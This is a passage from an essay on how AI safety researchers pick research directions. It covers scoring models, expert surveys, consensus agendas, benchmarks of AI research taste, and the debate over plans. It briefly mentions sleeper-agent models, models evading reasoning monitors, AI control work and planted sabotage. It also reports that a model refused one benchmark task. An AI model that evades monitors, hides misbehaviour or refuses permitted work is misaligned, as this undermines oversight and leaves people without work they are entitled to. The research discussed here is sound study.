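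Max Dalton, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's, built a mathematical model of how money and people turn into progress on a safety problem, partly to compare strategy research with technical research. According to the Future of Life Institute, technical projects suited the model best because their feedback is clearer. The Global Priorities Project planned a model that would combine diminishing returns with uncertainty about scenarios, and use past predictions about how people would deal with coming challenges to estimate near-sightedness. Users of such models need to avoid favouring technical work just because its results are easier to count.

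*Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (Dalton and Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017), which is about charities, argues that returns usually fall gradually, partly because nobody knows exactly where the limit is. A researcher who hears that a direction has enough people should therefore lower its score but not set it to zero.

AI companies' own plans can matter more than the number of researchers. According to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, work similar to what the companies already do usually changes little, while policy advocacy and more ambitious safety methods change more. A company that receives a free monitoring tool might spend less on building its own. If the chance that nobody else would build the tool in time were 25% instead of 50%, direction X would remove 1 point in the short scenario instead of 2, and Y would be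 the better choice.

### Hamming's question and a group that chose three times

The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their fields were, and then why they weren't working on them. He counted a problem as important only if somebody had a reasonable way to attack it, which ruled out time travel despite the enormous consequences it would have. Asking his question can help researchers notice the drift towards easy work that Wentworth describes, but beginners may not be able to answer it.

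*How (not) to choose a research project* describes three weeks that Garrett, Chu and Johannes spent with Wentworth in the MATS training programme. Each of them wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard, drew an arrow down to each problem that makes it hard, and then did the same for each of those problems. They merged the resulting trees and looked for problems that kept coming up. One was that nobody had precise definitions of concepts such as agency and optimisation, so they decided to look for a general method of defining intuitive concepts. They planned to test it by asking people to use it on simple ideas such as roundness. They dropped the project after reading a book on probability theory and talking to another researcher.

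Their second idea was a better version of information theory. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would solve alignment, and they didn't have one. For their third project, they planned to compare the weights of language models before and after reinforcement learning, which seems to make models more like agents.

The group concluded that looking for the single most important problem had been a mistake. They didn't know enough to identify it, and they struggled to think of ways to approach it. They now recommend listing several very important problems and looking for a clever way to approach any of them, which is close to Hamming's own test. In hindsight, they would also have made a second tree after reading existing research, because the first ignored obstacles others had already met. They came to prefer experiments that yield a lot of information even when the hypothesis is wrong.

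They also learned not to read too much into praise. Wentworth had called their first idea the best he had heard yet, but it was one of the first he had seen from their cohort, and the others were even worse. Someone who wants feedback needs to ask whether a project is worth doing, as well as how it compares with other proposals.

The third project also had a critic, who doubted that anyone could separate changes in agency from changes in ability or goals, and suggested starting with much smaller models. Garrett and colleagues wrote before they had results, so nobody can tell from their account whether the final choice was good. But they needed only a few conversations and some reading to reject two projects before anyone spent months on them.

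### Starting from a problem or from a result

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, chooses projects in two ways. Sometimes he works top-down, picking a problem and then looking for an approach. Other times he works bottom-up, pursuing something that seems to work while thinking about what it might be useful for. Many projects mix the two. His team chose to work on jailbreak resistance because the problem was urgent, but used early results to guide the choice between training the model to resist and adding a separate monitor.

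For a bottom-up idea, Perez does about a day of experiments, writes up the results and the motivation, and asks others for comments. He also writes two-page proposals that set out the problem, a possible solution and the experiments. The most useful comment is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely. He considers it a warning sign if each experiment takes more than a day, or if the first one takes a month to set up, though he thinks RLHF may have been worth that much time.

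Perez once paid a contractor to write tests of whether models express a desire for power, and each round took about a week. Over one weekend, he got a language model to write the tests instead and could then produce hundreds. This was so much more promising than his main project that he switched. He thinks researchers often get stuck on work that makes some progress but never clearly succeeds, because they see that continuing would do some good and forget to ask whether another project would do more.

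One commenter called this approach a recipe for mediocre projects, arguing that quick experiments on subjects people already discuss have almost no counterfactual impact because somebody else would probably have done them anyway. Perez suspects that they disagree partly about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. He thinks fast work on promising agendas adds a lot if they lack people, but accepts that his approach is wrong if the existing agendas are poor.

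The bottom-up method also depends on experiments that are quick and easy to run. For more conceptual work, Perez recommends spending longer thinking about the question. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kinds of misaligned model were worth building. This helped lead to the team's work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that safety training failed to remove. Perez expects a purely bottom-up approach to work less well for junior researchers unless they have a mentor.

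Google DeepMind's interpretability team also combines two ways of choosing problems, according to a companion post to its 2025 announcement. It works backwards from several theories of change, such as finding out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or just confused. It also chooses "robustly useful settings", which resemble important aspects of future AI and where progress could help in several ways. One example is the long written reasoning of current models. Understanding it better could explain misbehaviour and help investigators check actions that a monitor has flagged. Researchers need at least one plausible account of how their work would help, but they don't have to rely on it entirely.

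Such settings are more likely to stay useful when plans change. If a line of work has three possible uses, each with an independent 30% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one will matter is about 66%. The figure is lower if all three depend on the same assumption, such as that models will keep reasoning in words. The team thinks developers will probably move to models that reason in lists of numbers, and considers learning to translate those lists a high priority. But it doubts that much useful work is possible yet, because it is unclear which of today's versions of such models resemble future ones.

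Google DeepMind does not count toy models or very small language models as robustly useful settings, because their quirks may not appear in frontier systems. This conflicts with the advice Garrett's group received. Small models make experiments faster, but researchers who use them need a stronger argument that the results will carry over.

### Personal comparative advantage

Two people with the same strategic model may have good reasons to choose different directions. Cotton-Barratt explains comparative advantage with characters from *Harry Potter*. Hermione is best at everything, but she can't do all three tasks, so the friends have to divide them in a way that gets all three done well. Suppose Ana would remove 4 units of risk by working on direction X and 3 by working on Y, while Ben would remove 3 on X and 1 on Y. If both directions need someone, Ana should take Y even though she is better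 at X, because together they would then remove 6 units instead of 5.

A researcher's skill multiplies the value of a project, so it can't make an irrelevant project useful. Cotton-Barratt also advises people to ask others whether they have the potential to be good researchers, because self-confidence varies so much. Dividing the work well also depends on knowing what other groups are doing. Perez suggests a half-hour conversation with any group that seems to have the same idea. He finds that the two groups are usually working on different problems. If they aren't, and the other group has already made progress, he would join it or move to something else.

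### Cheap tests and stopping rules

A short test can save a lot of time even if it is unreliable. Suppose a project takes 12 months and has a 30% chance of success. If a test in the first month identifies two-thirds of the projects that would fail, dropping them cuts the average time per project to about 6.9 months without losing any successes. Even if the test also wrongly rejects a third of the projects that would succeed, the researcher gets nearly 40% more successes per month than without the test, provided there are equally promising projects to move on to.

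Before running a test, researchers should write down what result would make them stop, because it is easy to find reasons to continue once the results are in. Someone working on direction X might write, "If the monitor catches fewer than half of the planted acts of sabotage by the end of March, I will switch to Y." Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration is a similar but looser rule. The team also recommends stepping back every few days to ask what the main idea is, and talking to someone outside the project when the time is up. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* suggests considering in advance how easy a project would be to leave.

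Junior researchers can explore alternatives to their current project by talking to people and writing short proposals, without running two projects at once. Perez advises most of them against running two, because a newcomer may need about 20 hours a week just to keep up with one project. Someone who works 30 hours a week then has only 10 left to contribute.

Quick tests favour work that gives quick results, which is the bias Wentworth complained about. A theory that takes ten years to develop can't be tested in a day, but Yudkowsky's request for an example took only one conversation. A theorist could also spend a few weeks trying to derive one simple result the theory should explain. A single failure would be weak evidence against such a long project, so the stopping rule should allow several attempts.

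### Where scoring goes wrong

A precise result can depend on guesses. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 forum post by a first-year university student, calculated that a new safety researcher does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to the charities GiveWell recommends. The result depends heavily on how much each doubling of safety research reduces the risk. Nobody has measured this, so the student used 5%, the lower end of a range suggested by a forum commenter.

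The student also cited the forecasting group Samotsvety for a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The result is roughly proportional to this probability, so the correction alone would raise it to around $170 million a year. Expert surveys can provide better inputs for some parts of such a calculation, but not for the effect of research when nobody has measured that effect.

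The calculation also left out the possibility that safety research does harm. When a commenter raised this, the student suggested a 90% chance that doubling the research lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. That cuts the expected benefit only from 10% to 8%. The commenter thought it was less important to improve the estimate than to explain how past safety work had done harm and how a new researcher would avoid repeating it.

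The formula multiplies a method's chance of success by its chance of use, which is correct only if the two are independent within each scenario. Suppose companies take safety seriously in half of all futures. In those futures, a method has an 80% chance of working, because companies help develop it, and an 80% chance of being used. In the other half, both chances are 20%. Each chance averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true chance that the method both works and gets used is 34%. Treating the two kinds of future as separate scenarios removes the error.

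A mistake that affects every direction equally doesn't change the ranking. Someone who overrates all projects by half will still choose the right one. Mistakes about timelines matter more, because they raise one direction's score while lowering another's.

Omitting a scenario can reverse a ranking, however carefully the researcher estimates the others. The invented example has no scenario in which governments halt AI development for decades. If a halt has a 10% chance, the probabilities of the other three scenarios shrink proportionally. The monitoring tool would be useless during a halt, but researchers would have time to finish the theory, which might again remove 5 points of risk. Direction Y, the theory, would then remove an expected 1.54 points of risk, compared with 1.21 for the monitoring tool. Even a 4% chance of a halt would be enough to put Direction Y ahead. Before refining the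 probabilities, a researcher should therefore show the list of scenarios to people with different strategic models and ask what is missing.

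## What expert judgement and AI judgement can supply

When researchers can't measure the value of a research direction, they can still ask experts to judge it. Several groups have done this on a large scale since 2022, and in 2026 others tested whether AI systems could help make these judgements. Nobody can yet compare either kind of judgement with the final outcome, so the evidence covers narrower questions, such as how often experts agree and how well AI systems choose experiments.

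### Surveys and interviews

An analyst can use the 2022 Rethink Priorities survey to rank its 53 intermediate goals by popularity. Respondents could also suggest other goals, and they estimated the risk of existential catastrophe and when transformative AI would arrive. An analyst can use those estimates to check whether people who expect transformative AI soon favour different goals.

About 47% of the people invited took part, compared with 10% in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of technical research. But Rethink Priorities had invited people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, so the list probably included few who rejected that whole approach. The results were also hard to discuss in public, because readers at first had to request access. In July 2023 Rethink Priorities opened them to anyone with the link, but it kept its rules about sharing the contents.

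A survey of this kind can show which goals people prefer, but interviews are better at finding out why. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean asked 17 AI safety experts how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But McLean found more opposition to such views than expected, and more division on many important questions than an outsider might think. Seventeen interviews can show that these divisions exist, but they can't measure how common each view is in the field.

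### Consensus agendas

Participants in large meetings have found it easier to agree, at least about topics. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical safety research. They included staff of the leading American AI companies, Chinese academics and officials from several governments. A committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had prepared a draft by combining proposals from the International AI Safety Report with agendas from companies, academics and government institutes. The committee sent the draft to all the participants, and after several rounds of comments and changes it became *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). It lists research problems in assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment, but does not rank them.

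A second meeting in May 2026 led to a revision, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The main change was to make societal resilience, previously a subsection of control, a fourth area. The contributors thought growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. They also singled out three unranked needs: protection against misuse, safety methods for openly available models, and tests and controls that still work when an AI system undermines oversight. A companion report covered the risks of AI agents.

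People can support the same research topic for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience because they think risks arise when people deploy AI, and that society will have decades to adapt. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years might also favour it, because copies of dangerous models will soon be in many hands. Both sides would put resilience on a list of research topics, but they would disagree about which defences to build first and whether there is time to finish them.

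Such an agreement can include people from organisations with very different strategies. The contributors in 2025 included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and staff of OpenAI, all in a personal capacity. MIRI wants governments to halt frontier development, Redwood works on safeguards for companies that continue, and OpenAI is one of those companies. Agreement was easier because the scope covered only technical research, not whether to stop development. A researcher can use the resulting list of research problems to find ones they have overlooked, but it gives little help in choosing between two of them.

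Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also ranked their topics in *AI Security Priorities*. They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society through interviews and a workshop. Participants scored each area of AI security separately for importance and cost-effectiveness, and the six most important areas were quite different from the six most cost-effective.

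| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | A hub of trusted security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for testing AI security with simulated attacks |
| 3 | Rules on what AI agents have permission to do | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Hardware that protects AI systems while they run | Risk management for AI agents |
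| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how an AI might attack its own hosting infrastructure |
| 6 | Partnerships between government and AI companies | Sharing information about threats and incidents |

Only information sharing appears in both columns. A small organisation that chose its work by importance alone would work on national deterrence, where it could probably achieve little, even though it could build a good resource hub. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying importance by tractability, but readers cannot tell from a single score which of the two made a topic rank highly.

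Three of the authors also had money at stake because they work for Irregular, a company that sells simulated attacks and security audits. Two of them own shares in it. Specifications for simulated attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The experts determined the ranking, but Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other authors, told its independent reviewers about these conflicts and asked them to look for bias.

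Shlegeris is an author of this agenda and contributed to the one from Singapore. Many lists of priorities draw on the same people and earlier documents, so a topic that appears on four lists doesn't have four independent endorsements.

### Where the effort goes

Another way to find out what researchers favour is to look at their output. An annual review of technical AI safety gathered about 800 links to work from 2025. It lists 57 outputs on attacking current models to find faults, 44 on sparse autoencoders and related methods, 34 on testing capabilities, 22 on controlling AI systems that may be working against their developers, and 17 on monitoring models' written reasoning. It lists 10 on agent foundations, which includes work like the ten-year theory of AI systems' goals.

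The reviewers admit that they mostly capture legible work, meaning things people can already write a paper about. They left out most policy work, spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. The first version also contained some false entries. The company AE Studio pointed out that three titles listed among its outputs did not exist and looked as if a language model had invented them.

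The counts are therefore weak evidence of what experts think is most valuable. A team that attacks current models can publish several papers in a year, while a theorist may need several years for one. Wentworth's account of selection also predicts this pattern. There were 44 outputs on sparse autoencoders, for example, even though Google DeepMind had already given that work a lower priority.

### How often experts agree about a proposal

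Agreement about broad topics might still be useful if experts also agreed about particular projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they do, using 10 empirical safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. The 135 proposals they scored were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and came in groups of three that answered the same question. Four researchers scored each group alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

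Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, little more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. These cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion.

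Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI would behave. In another 21% they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Written strategic models could make both kinds of disagreement explicit, though they wouldn't necessarily settle them. But in 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one person did not know about relevant earlier work.

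The test may understate how well experts can judge research. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been more alike than the options a researcher usually faces, and some judges were working outside their specialism. Still, a funder who asks one adviser to choose between two plausible projects should expect another adviser to disagree quite often. Asking advisers how confident they are, and discarding low-confidence answers, would help.

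Baig and colleagues then tested AI systems on the clearest cases, which were 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher, scoring out of five, had put one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, up from 48% when it had less time to reason. The other models did about as well as chance.

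Part of the gap arose because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions for both the models and the researchers warned against this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement also objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their judgements. One author accepted that description but thought varying a model's reasoning time was a more principled test.

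The 77% figure is also not a general measure of human skill, because it comes from cases chosen for their high agreement. The right answer is defined as whichever proposal a confident researcher preferred, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them.

### Choosing experiments

AI systems do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem and supplied a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and measures only the second and third. Its eight tasks are drawn from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI system under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, carried it out, to separate the choice of experiments from the ability to write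 code.

The researchers gave each attempt 40 hours on one specialised chip. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. If a model took 20 hours to reach a score that the best expert attempt reached in 40, it used computing time twice as efficiently. By this measure Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result.

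An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing time they used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

Anthropic has reportedly seen something similar in real research sessions. According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step to the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. Here too, the models were proposing steps within a project that a person had already started.

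Models seem to do much better when they know how their results will be scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the lower figure is unfair to the model because the experts had known the scoring method. But people who choose research directions constantly have to work without knowing how their results will be scored.

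Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used their results to adjust the AI Futures Project's model. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, the adjustment moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, partly because they had to assume that AI is improving as fast at choosing problems as it is at choosing experiments.

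### Inventing methods and recognising what matters

Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 model submissions and found none with an essential component that was new to the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most efficient attempts. The experts' submissions had no such component either, so this doesn't show that models are less inventive than people. But they warn that progress may slow if further gains depend on new ideas.

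In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and left them to do the research. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

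The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met. Their first ideas were also good and resembled the ones the original authors had started with. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets and gave up the most ambitious ones within about ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

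AI reviewers had found many of the faults that the human graders later criticised. But they listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. When told that the research design was unsound, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also asked 12 collaborators for predictions before showing them any results. The median chance they gave of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Most correctly expected failures of creativity and judgement, but nine of the 11 who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in endless technical errors.

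### Is the choice of direction now the bottleneck?

If AI can carry out experiments but can't tell which ones matter, people who can tell should become more valuable. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded one of the papers for Kirgis and colleagues, had made this argument in March in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). He thought alignment research had a greater shortage of precise questions and good judgement about directions than of people to carry out the work. Three of his team's five agendas lacked clear questions. He advised funders to stop paying for implementation and back senior researchers with good taste.

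Suppose a project needs two weeks to frame the question and 20 weeks to carry out. If AI makes the second stage ten times faster, the project takes four weeks instead of 22, and the share of time spent framing the question rises from 9% to 50%.

But when research takes less effort to carry out, a bad choice of direction also matters less, because researchers can try more directions. Suppose one researcher picks a good direction half the time and another does so a fifth of the time. With one attempt each, the first is 2.5 times as likely to succeed. With five independent attempts each, their chances of succeeding at least once are 97% and 67%, a ratio of only about 1.4. This works only if researchers can recognise a good direction after trying it. They can in much of machine learning, where a good direction raises a score, and Africa himself notes that brute force partly replaces intuition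 there. Strategic questions usually don't allow this, so his argument is strongest for choices that have no metric.

Africa sorted research into four kinds and forecast how far AI would automate each. His 18-month forecast for judgement runs until September 2027, so only half of that time has passed.

| Kind of work | Forecast in March 2026 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months | Agents did nearly all the engineering for two research papers without help |
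| Open-ended work within one field | Steady progress, slower in theory than in experiments | Opus 5.5 beat experts at choosing experiments, but none of the model submissions examined contained a new component |
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | Perhaps twice as productive with AI as a sparring partner, but no big change within 18 months | Agents misjudged what evidence would settle a question |
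| Choosing research directions | Probably the last to be automated | The best model agreed with confident experts on 60% of proposals, against 77% for other experts |

The forecast has been accurate so far. The evidence for the third row is the weakest, because the agents began with questions that people had already made fairly precise. That evidence also includes Africa's own grading, but the other paper, which somebody else graded, got an even lower mark.

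The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That would differ greatly from Africa's picture if those decisions included which problems to work on. But Anthropic was describing incremental work between major changes of approach. The percentage also counts a small adjustment the same as the choice of a research programme, so people could make 5% of the decisions and still make nearly all of the most important ones.

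The second half of the forecast is less secure than the first. If the trend in choosing experiments continues, models will be about eight times as efficient at it by September 2027. Africa suspected that taste might be a kind of search that only looks like intuition to people, in which case judgement about problems could improve suddenly too. He also thought better ways of checking alignment claims would let AI take over much of the work of framing questions. Some optimists he had heard from expected people to need much less strategic judgement, because they could establish that a system is safe by assembling many separate, checkable pieces of evidence.

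## Whether researchers need a big picture or a plan

People arguing about AI safety strategy often conflate three claims: that a researcher needs a model of the situation, that the field needs a plan that ends in success, and that every project needs a theory of change. Someone who rejects one may accept another. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, forecasts how AI will develop but sees no point in the kind of plan AI safety researchers usually ask for. Richard Ngo thinks theories of change discourage people from doing important science, yet he has written at length about the field's strategic mistakes.

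### Does a researcher need a model of the situation?

Even people who argue against plans use strategic models in their own work. A couple of years ago, Shah's team had to decide whether to invest in monitoring chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. As Shah and Farquhar (2026) recall in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the prevailing opinion was that this reasoning often misrepresented how the model reached its answer, so there was little point in reading it.

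The team thought this was mainly true of easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers and can return to the start only through the words the model writes, so part of any long chain of reasoning has to appear in the text. Shah also expected the design to last, because AI chips handle many calculations at once well but long sequences of them badly. He guessed that monitoring would stay useful for another four or five years.

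The team tested the argument and found that models struggled to evade a monitor when they needed written reasoning to do the task. It then began preparing safeguards for the time when nobody can read a model's reasoning. This is a small strategic model, with a forecast, a threat and a choice of research that follows from them. Shah and Farquhar believe their work helped change the field's opinion, though they are judging their own influence.

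Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, adds that researchers won't get the feedback they lack from the market. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't show in time which approach was wrong. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments but will have to rely on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

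### The 2022 challenge to AI developers

In 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI published a challenge on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. OpenAI had just described its approach to alignment, which relied on using relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for having a plan and making it public. They asked Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan.

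The plan they asked for could branch where a company expected to learn something later and could leave out sensitive details, but it had to be more concrete than a promise to be careful once AGI existed. They argued mainly that planning forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies. When new information arrives, they can also see which other decisions it affects.

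Suppose a company's safety team is relying on reading models' reasoning until 2030, but its engineers intend to switch in 2028 to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Each group's assumption is sensible on its own. Somebody who writes both in one document will see that the safety team's method would stop working two years too early, or three if the engineers move the switch to 2027.

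This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but a document covering only the next five years would provide the same benefit. Yudkowsky wanted much more. He wrote that worlds that survive have had a written, public plan for decades, and that the plan has no obvious gaping holes.

Publishing a plan exposes errors only if somebody reads it. DeepMind published its long technical approach in 2025, but Shah says that hardly anyone outside the company seems to care whether it is consistent or likely to work. One critic who pressed him for a plan had asked an AI system to summarise the paper instead of reading it, and Shah pointed out that the paper has a ten-page summary.

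### Forecasting and repeating

Shah's alternative is to forecast capabilities and risks for some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, depending on the subject. If the team found it wasn't prepared for what was coming, it might recommend slowing down, pausing or going to governments.

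Shah thinks it would be hubris to claim that anyone has identified every problem superintelligence will raise. His example comes from anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. On some theories, an AI and a human should reach different beliefs from the same evidence because they are different kinds of observer. If so, people might be wrong to delegate certain questions even to a perfectly aligned AI. Shah thinks somebody may have to deal with this before superintelligence, but he sees no reason to solve it now.

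He also gives an example of how quickly good advice can change. Two or three years before the interview, many people wanted developers to train models on more writing about alignment to make them better at alignment research. By the time of the interview, opinion had shifted towards filtering that writing out. A company that had promised to include it would have been stuck with a mistake. But this counts more against binding promises than against plans, since Yudkowsky and Soares wanted companies to revise their plans as they learned more.

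The critic replied that a large, important project should have a roadmap. Shah said this matched his experience of projects of up to about ten person-years of research, but not of large and complex ones. He added that company founders, who also have to do something new, don't usually get this advice. The critic then offered odds of at least ten to one that projects such as Apollo and Manhattan had early roadmaps, meaning a list of the core technical problems and some plausible solutions to try, even if people later discarded all the solutions.

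Shah answered that, by that standard, he and his colleagues had already given DeepMind a plan, but he didn't think people in AI safety used the word that way. He would therefore consider it misleading, but not exactly wrong, to say that DeepMind has no plan. He gave the example of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Everybody calls it a plan, though he doubts, and hasn't checked, that it had a long section on what to do if disagreements paralysed the United Nations.

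The critic hadn't checked the history of the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project either, but that history fits the modest definition of a roadmap much better than it fits Yudkowsky's. The Manhattan Project worked on several ways of producing bomb material in parallel because nobody knew which would work, and it abandoned its first design for a plutonium bomb in 1944. NASA chose its method of landing on the Moon more than a year after President Kennedy set the goal. Both projects had a list of problems and candidate solutions, and changed course when the solutions failed.

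The two still disagreed on one point after clearing up what they meant by the word. The critic wanted DeepMind to say loudly that it had no roadmap for misaligned superintelligence, so that its leaders could cite this when arguing against racing. Shah thinks the defences in the paper could work even for superintelligence, mostly through alignment rather than monitoring, but he expects problems he hasn't foreseen.

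### The first critical try

Shah accurately cites the twenty-sixth disagreement on Christiano's list. Christiano doesn't think surviving worlds have a plan of the kind Yudkowsky wants, and doubts that Yudkowsky knows what successful plans look like in practice. In the comments, Christiano added that if alignment is hard, whatever people end up doing won't closely follow any plan that exists today.

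Christiano still saw some value in planning. The same essay says that no current plan was likely to work without a lot of changes, and that a clearer plan further in advance would be better if the problem is severe and emerges quickly. Christiano thought the best possible world would have many good plans and extensive analysis of how they might play out, even if the plans weren't the main influence on decisions.

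One commenter objected to Yudkowsky's view that the Wright brothers learned to fly without anything he would count as a plan. Another replied that Yudkowsky accepts trial and error for most problems, including flight, where the Wright brothers could crash a glider and build a better one. But Yudkowsky argues that people must succeed on their first attempt to align the first AI capable of taking over, because they won't get another.

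Christiano agrees that people have to get this attempt right, but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures beforehand. Shah similarly argues that safety methods will at some stage have to carry over from AI systems that can't take over to systems that can, but that this step is much smaller than the one from today's models to superintelligence. Shah thinks the real disagreement is about how much progress the available experiments will allow. Someone can consider experiments extremely valuable and still believe there will be too few of them to solve alignment.

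Whether Shah's method works also depends on how long problems take to solve. Forecasting five years ahead is enough for a problem that researchers can solve in three years, but not for one that takes ten, such as developing a theory of how AI systems come to have goals. If AI made research ten times faster, five years of progress at the old pace would take six months.

Shah replies that the same AI systems would also speed up safety research. He thinks most alignment research closely resembles the research that makes AI more capable, so AI that can do one can do the other if companies provide the computing power. He is much less confident about governance, because it requires different skills and governments may be unwilling to use AI to work faster. He says that if he had to change career, speeding up governance would be one of his top two choices. Even on his view, then, the case for planning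 well ahead is stronger for laws and treaties than for technical research.

### Karnofsky's playbook

Holden Karnofsky prefers the word "playbook" to "plan". To him, "plan" suggests a situation like starting a company, where people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several difficult things. He doesn't think AI risk is like that. He believes humanity has some chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries, though he considers that chance far too low.

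His playbook contains four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. Some success with any of them should help a little and a lot of success should help a lot, even if people neglect the other three. For example, a few excellent security specialists could make it much harder for a state to steal a powerful model. A voluntary safety standard with loopholes could still put pressure on companies and give governments something to copy. He thinks most people can reasonably choose among the four by personal fit.

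The choice between a plan and a playbook depends partly on whether success needs everything to go right. Suppose success requires four things, each with a 50% chance. The chance of success is then about 6%, and raising one of the four to 60% adds only 1.25 percentage points. Raising all four to 60% adds 6.7 points, more than five times as much, so coordinating the work can help a lot. If one of the four has no chance, work on the others achieves nothing.

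Now suppose any one of four things would be enough for success, and each has a 20% chance. The chance of success is about 59%, and raising one of them to 30% adds 5 percentage points. People can make that contribution without knowing what anyone else is doing. Karnofsky's picture is closer to this case, and so is that of Christiano, who thinks there are many separate ways alignment might succeed.

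Real interventions fall somewhere between these extremes. Security can't protect a company from a misaligned system it deploys itself, and alignment methods don't help if thieves run a stolen model without them. Karnofsky calls one of the four, helping AI companies, the trickiest item on the list, with the most potential to make things worse, and many of his readers think it does more harm than good. He discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. People therefore need a model as well as a playbook, to recognise which plays might backfire.

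A later post, *What's the short timeline plan*, argued that lists like Karnofsky's are inadequate given the stakes if powerful AI comes soon, though it acknowledged that their writers hadn't meant them as full plans. This criticism applies most strongly to an AI company, which has to make all the decisions about its own models. An individual researcher can work on one item on the list and leave the rest to others.

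### Does every project need a theory of change?

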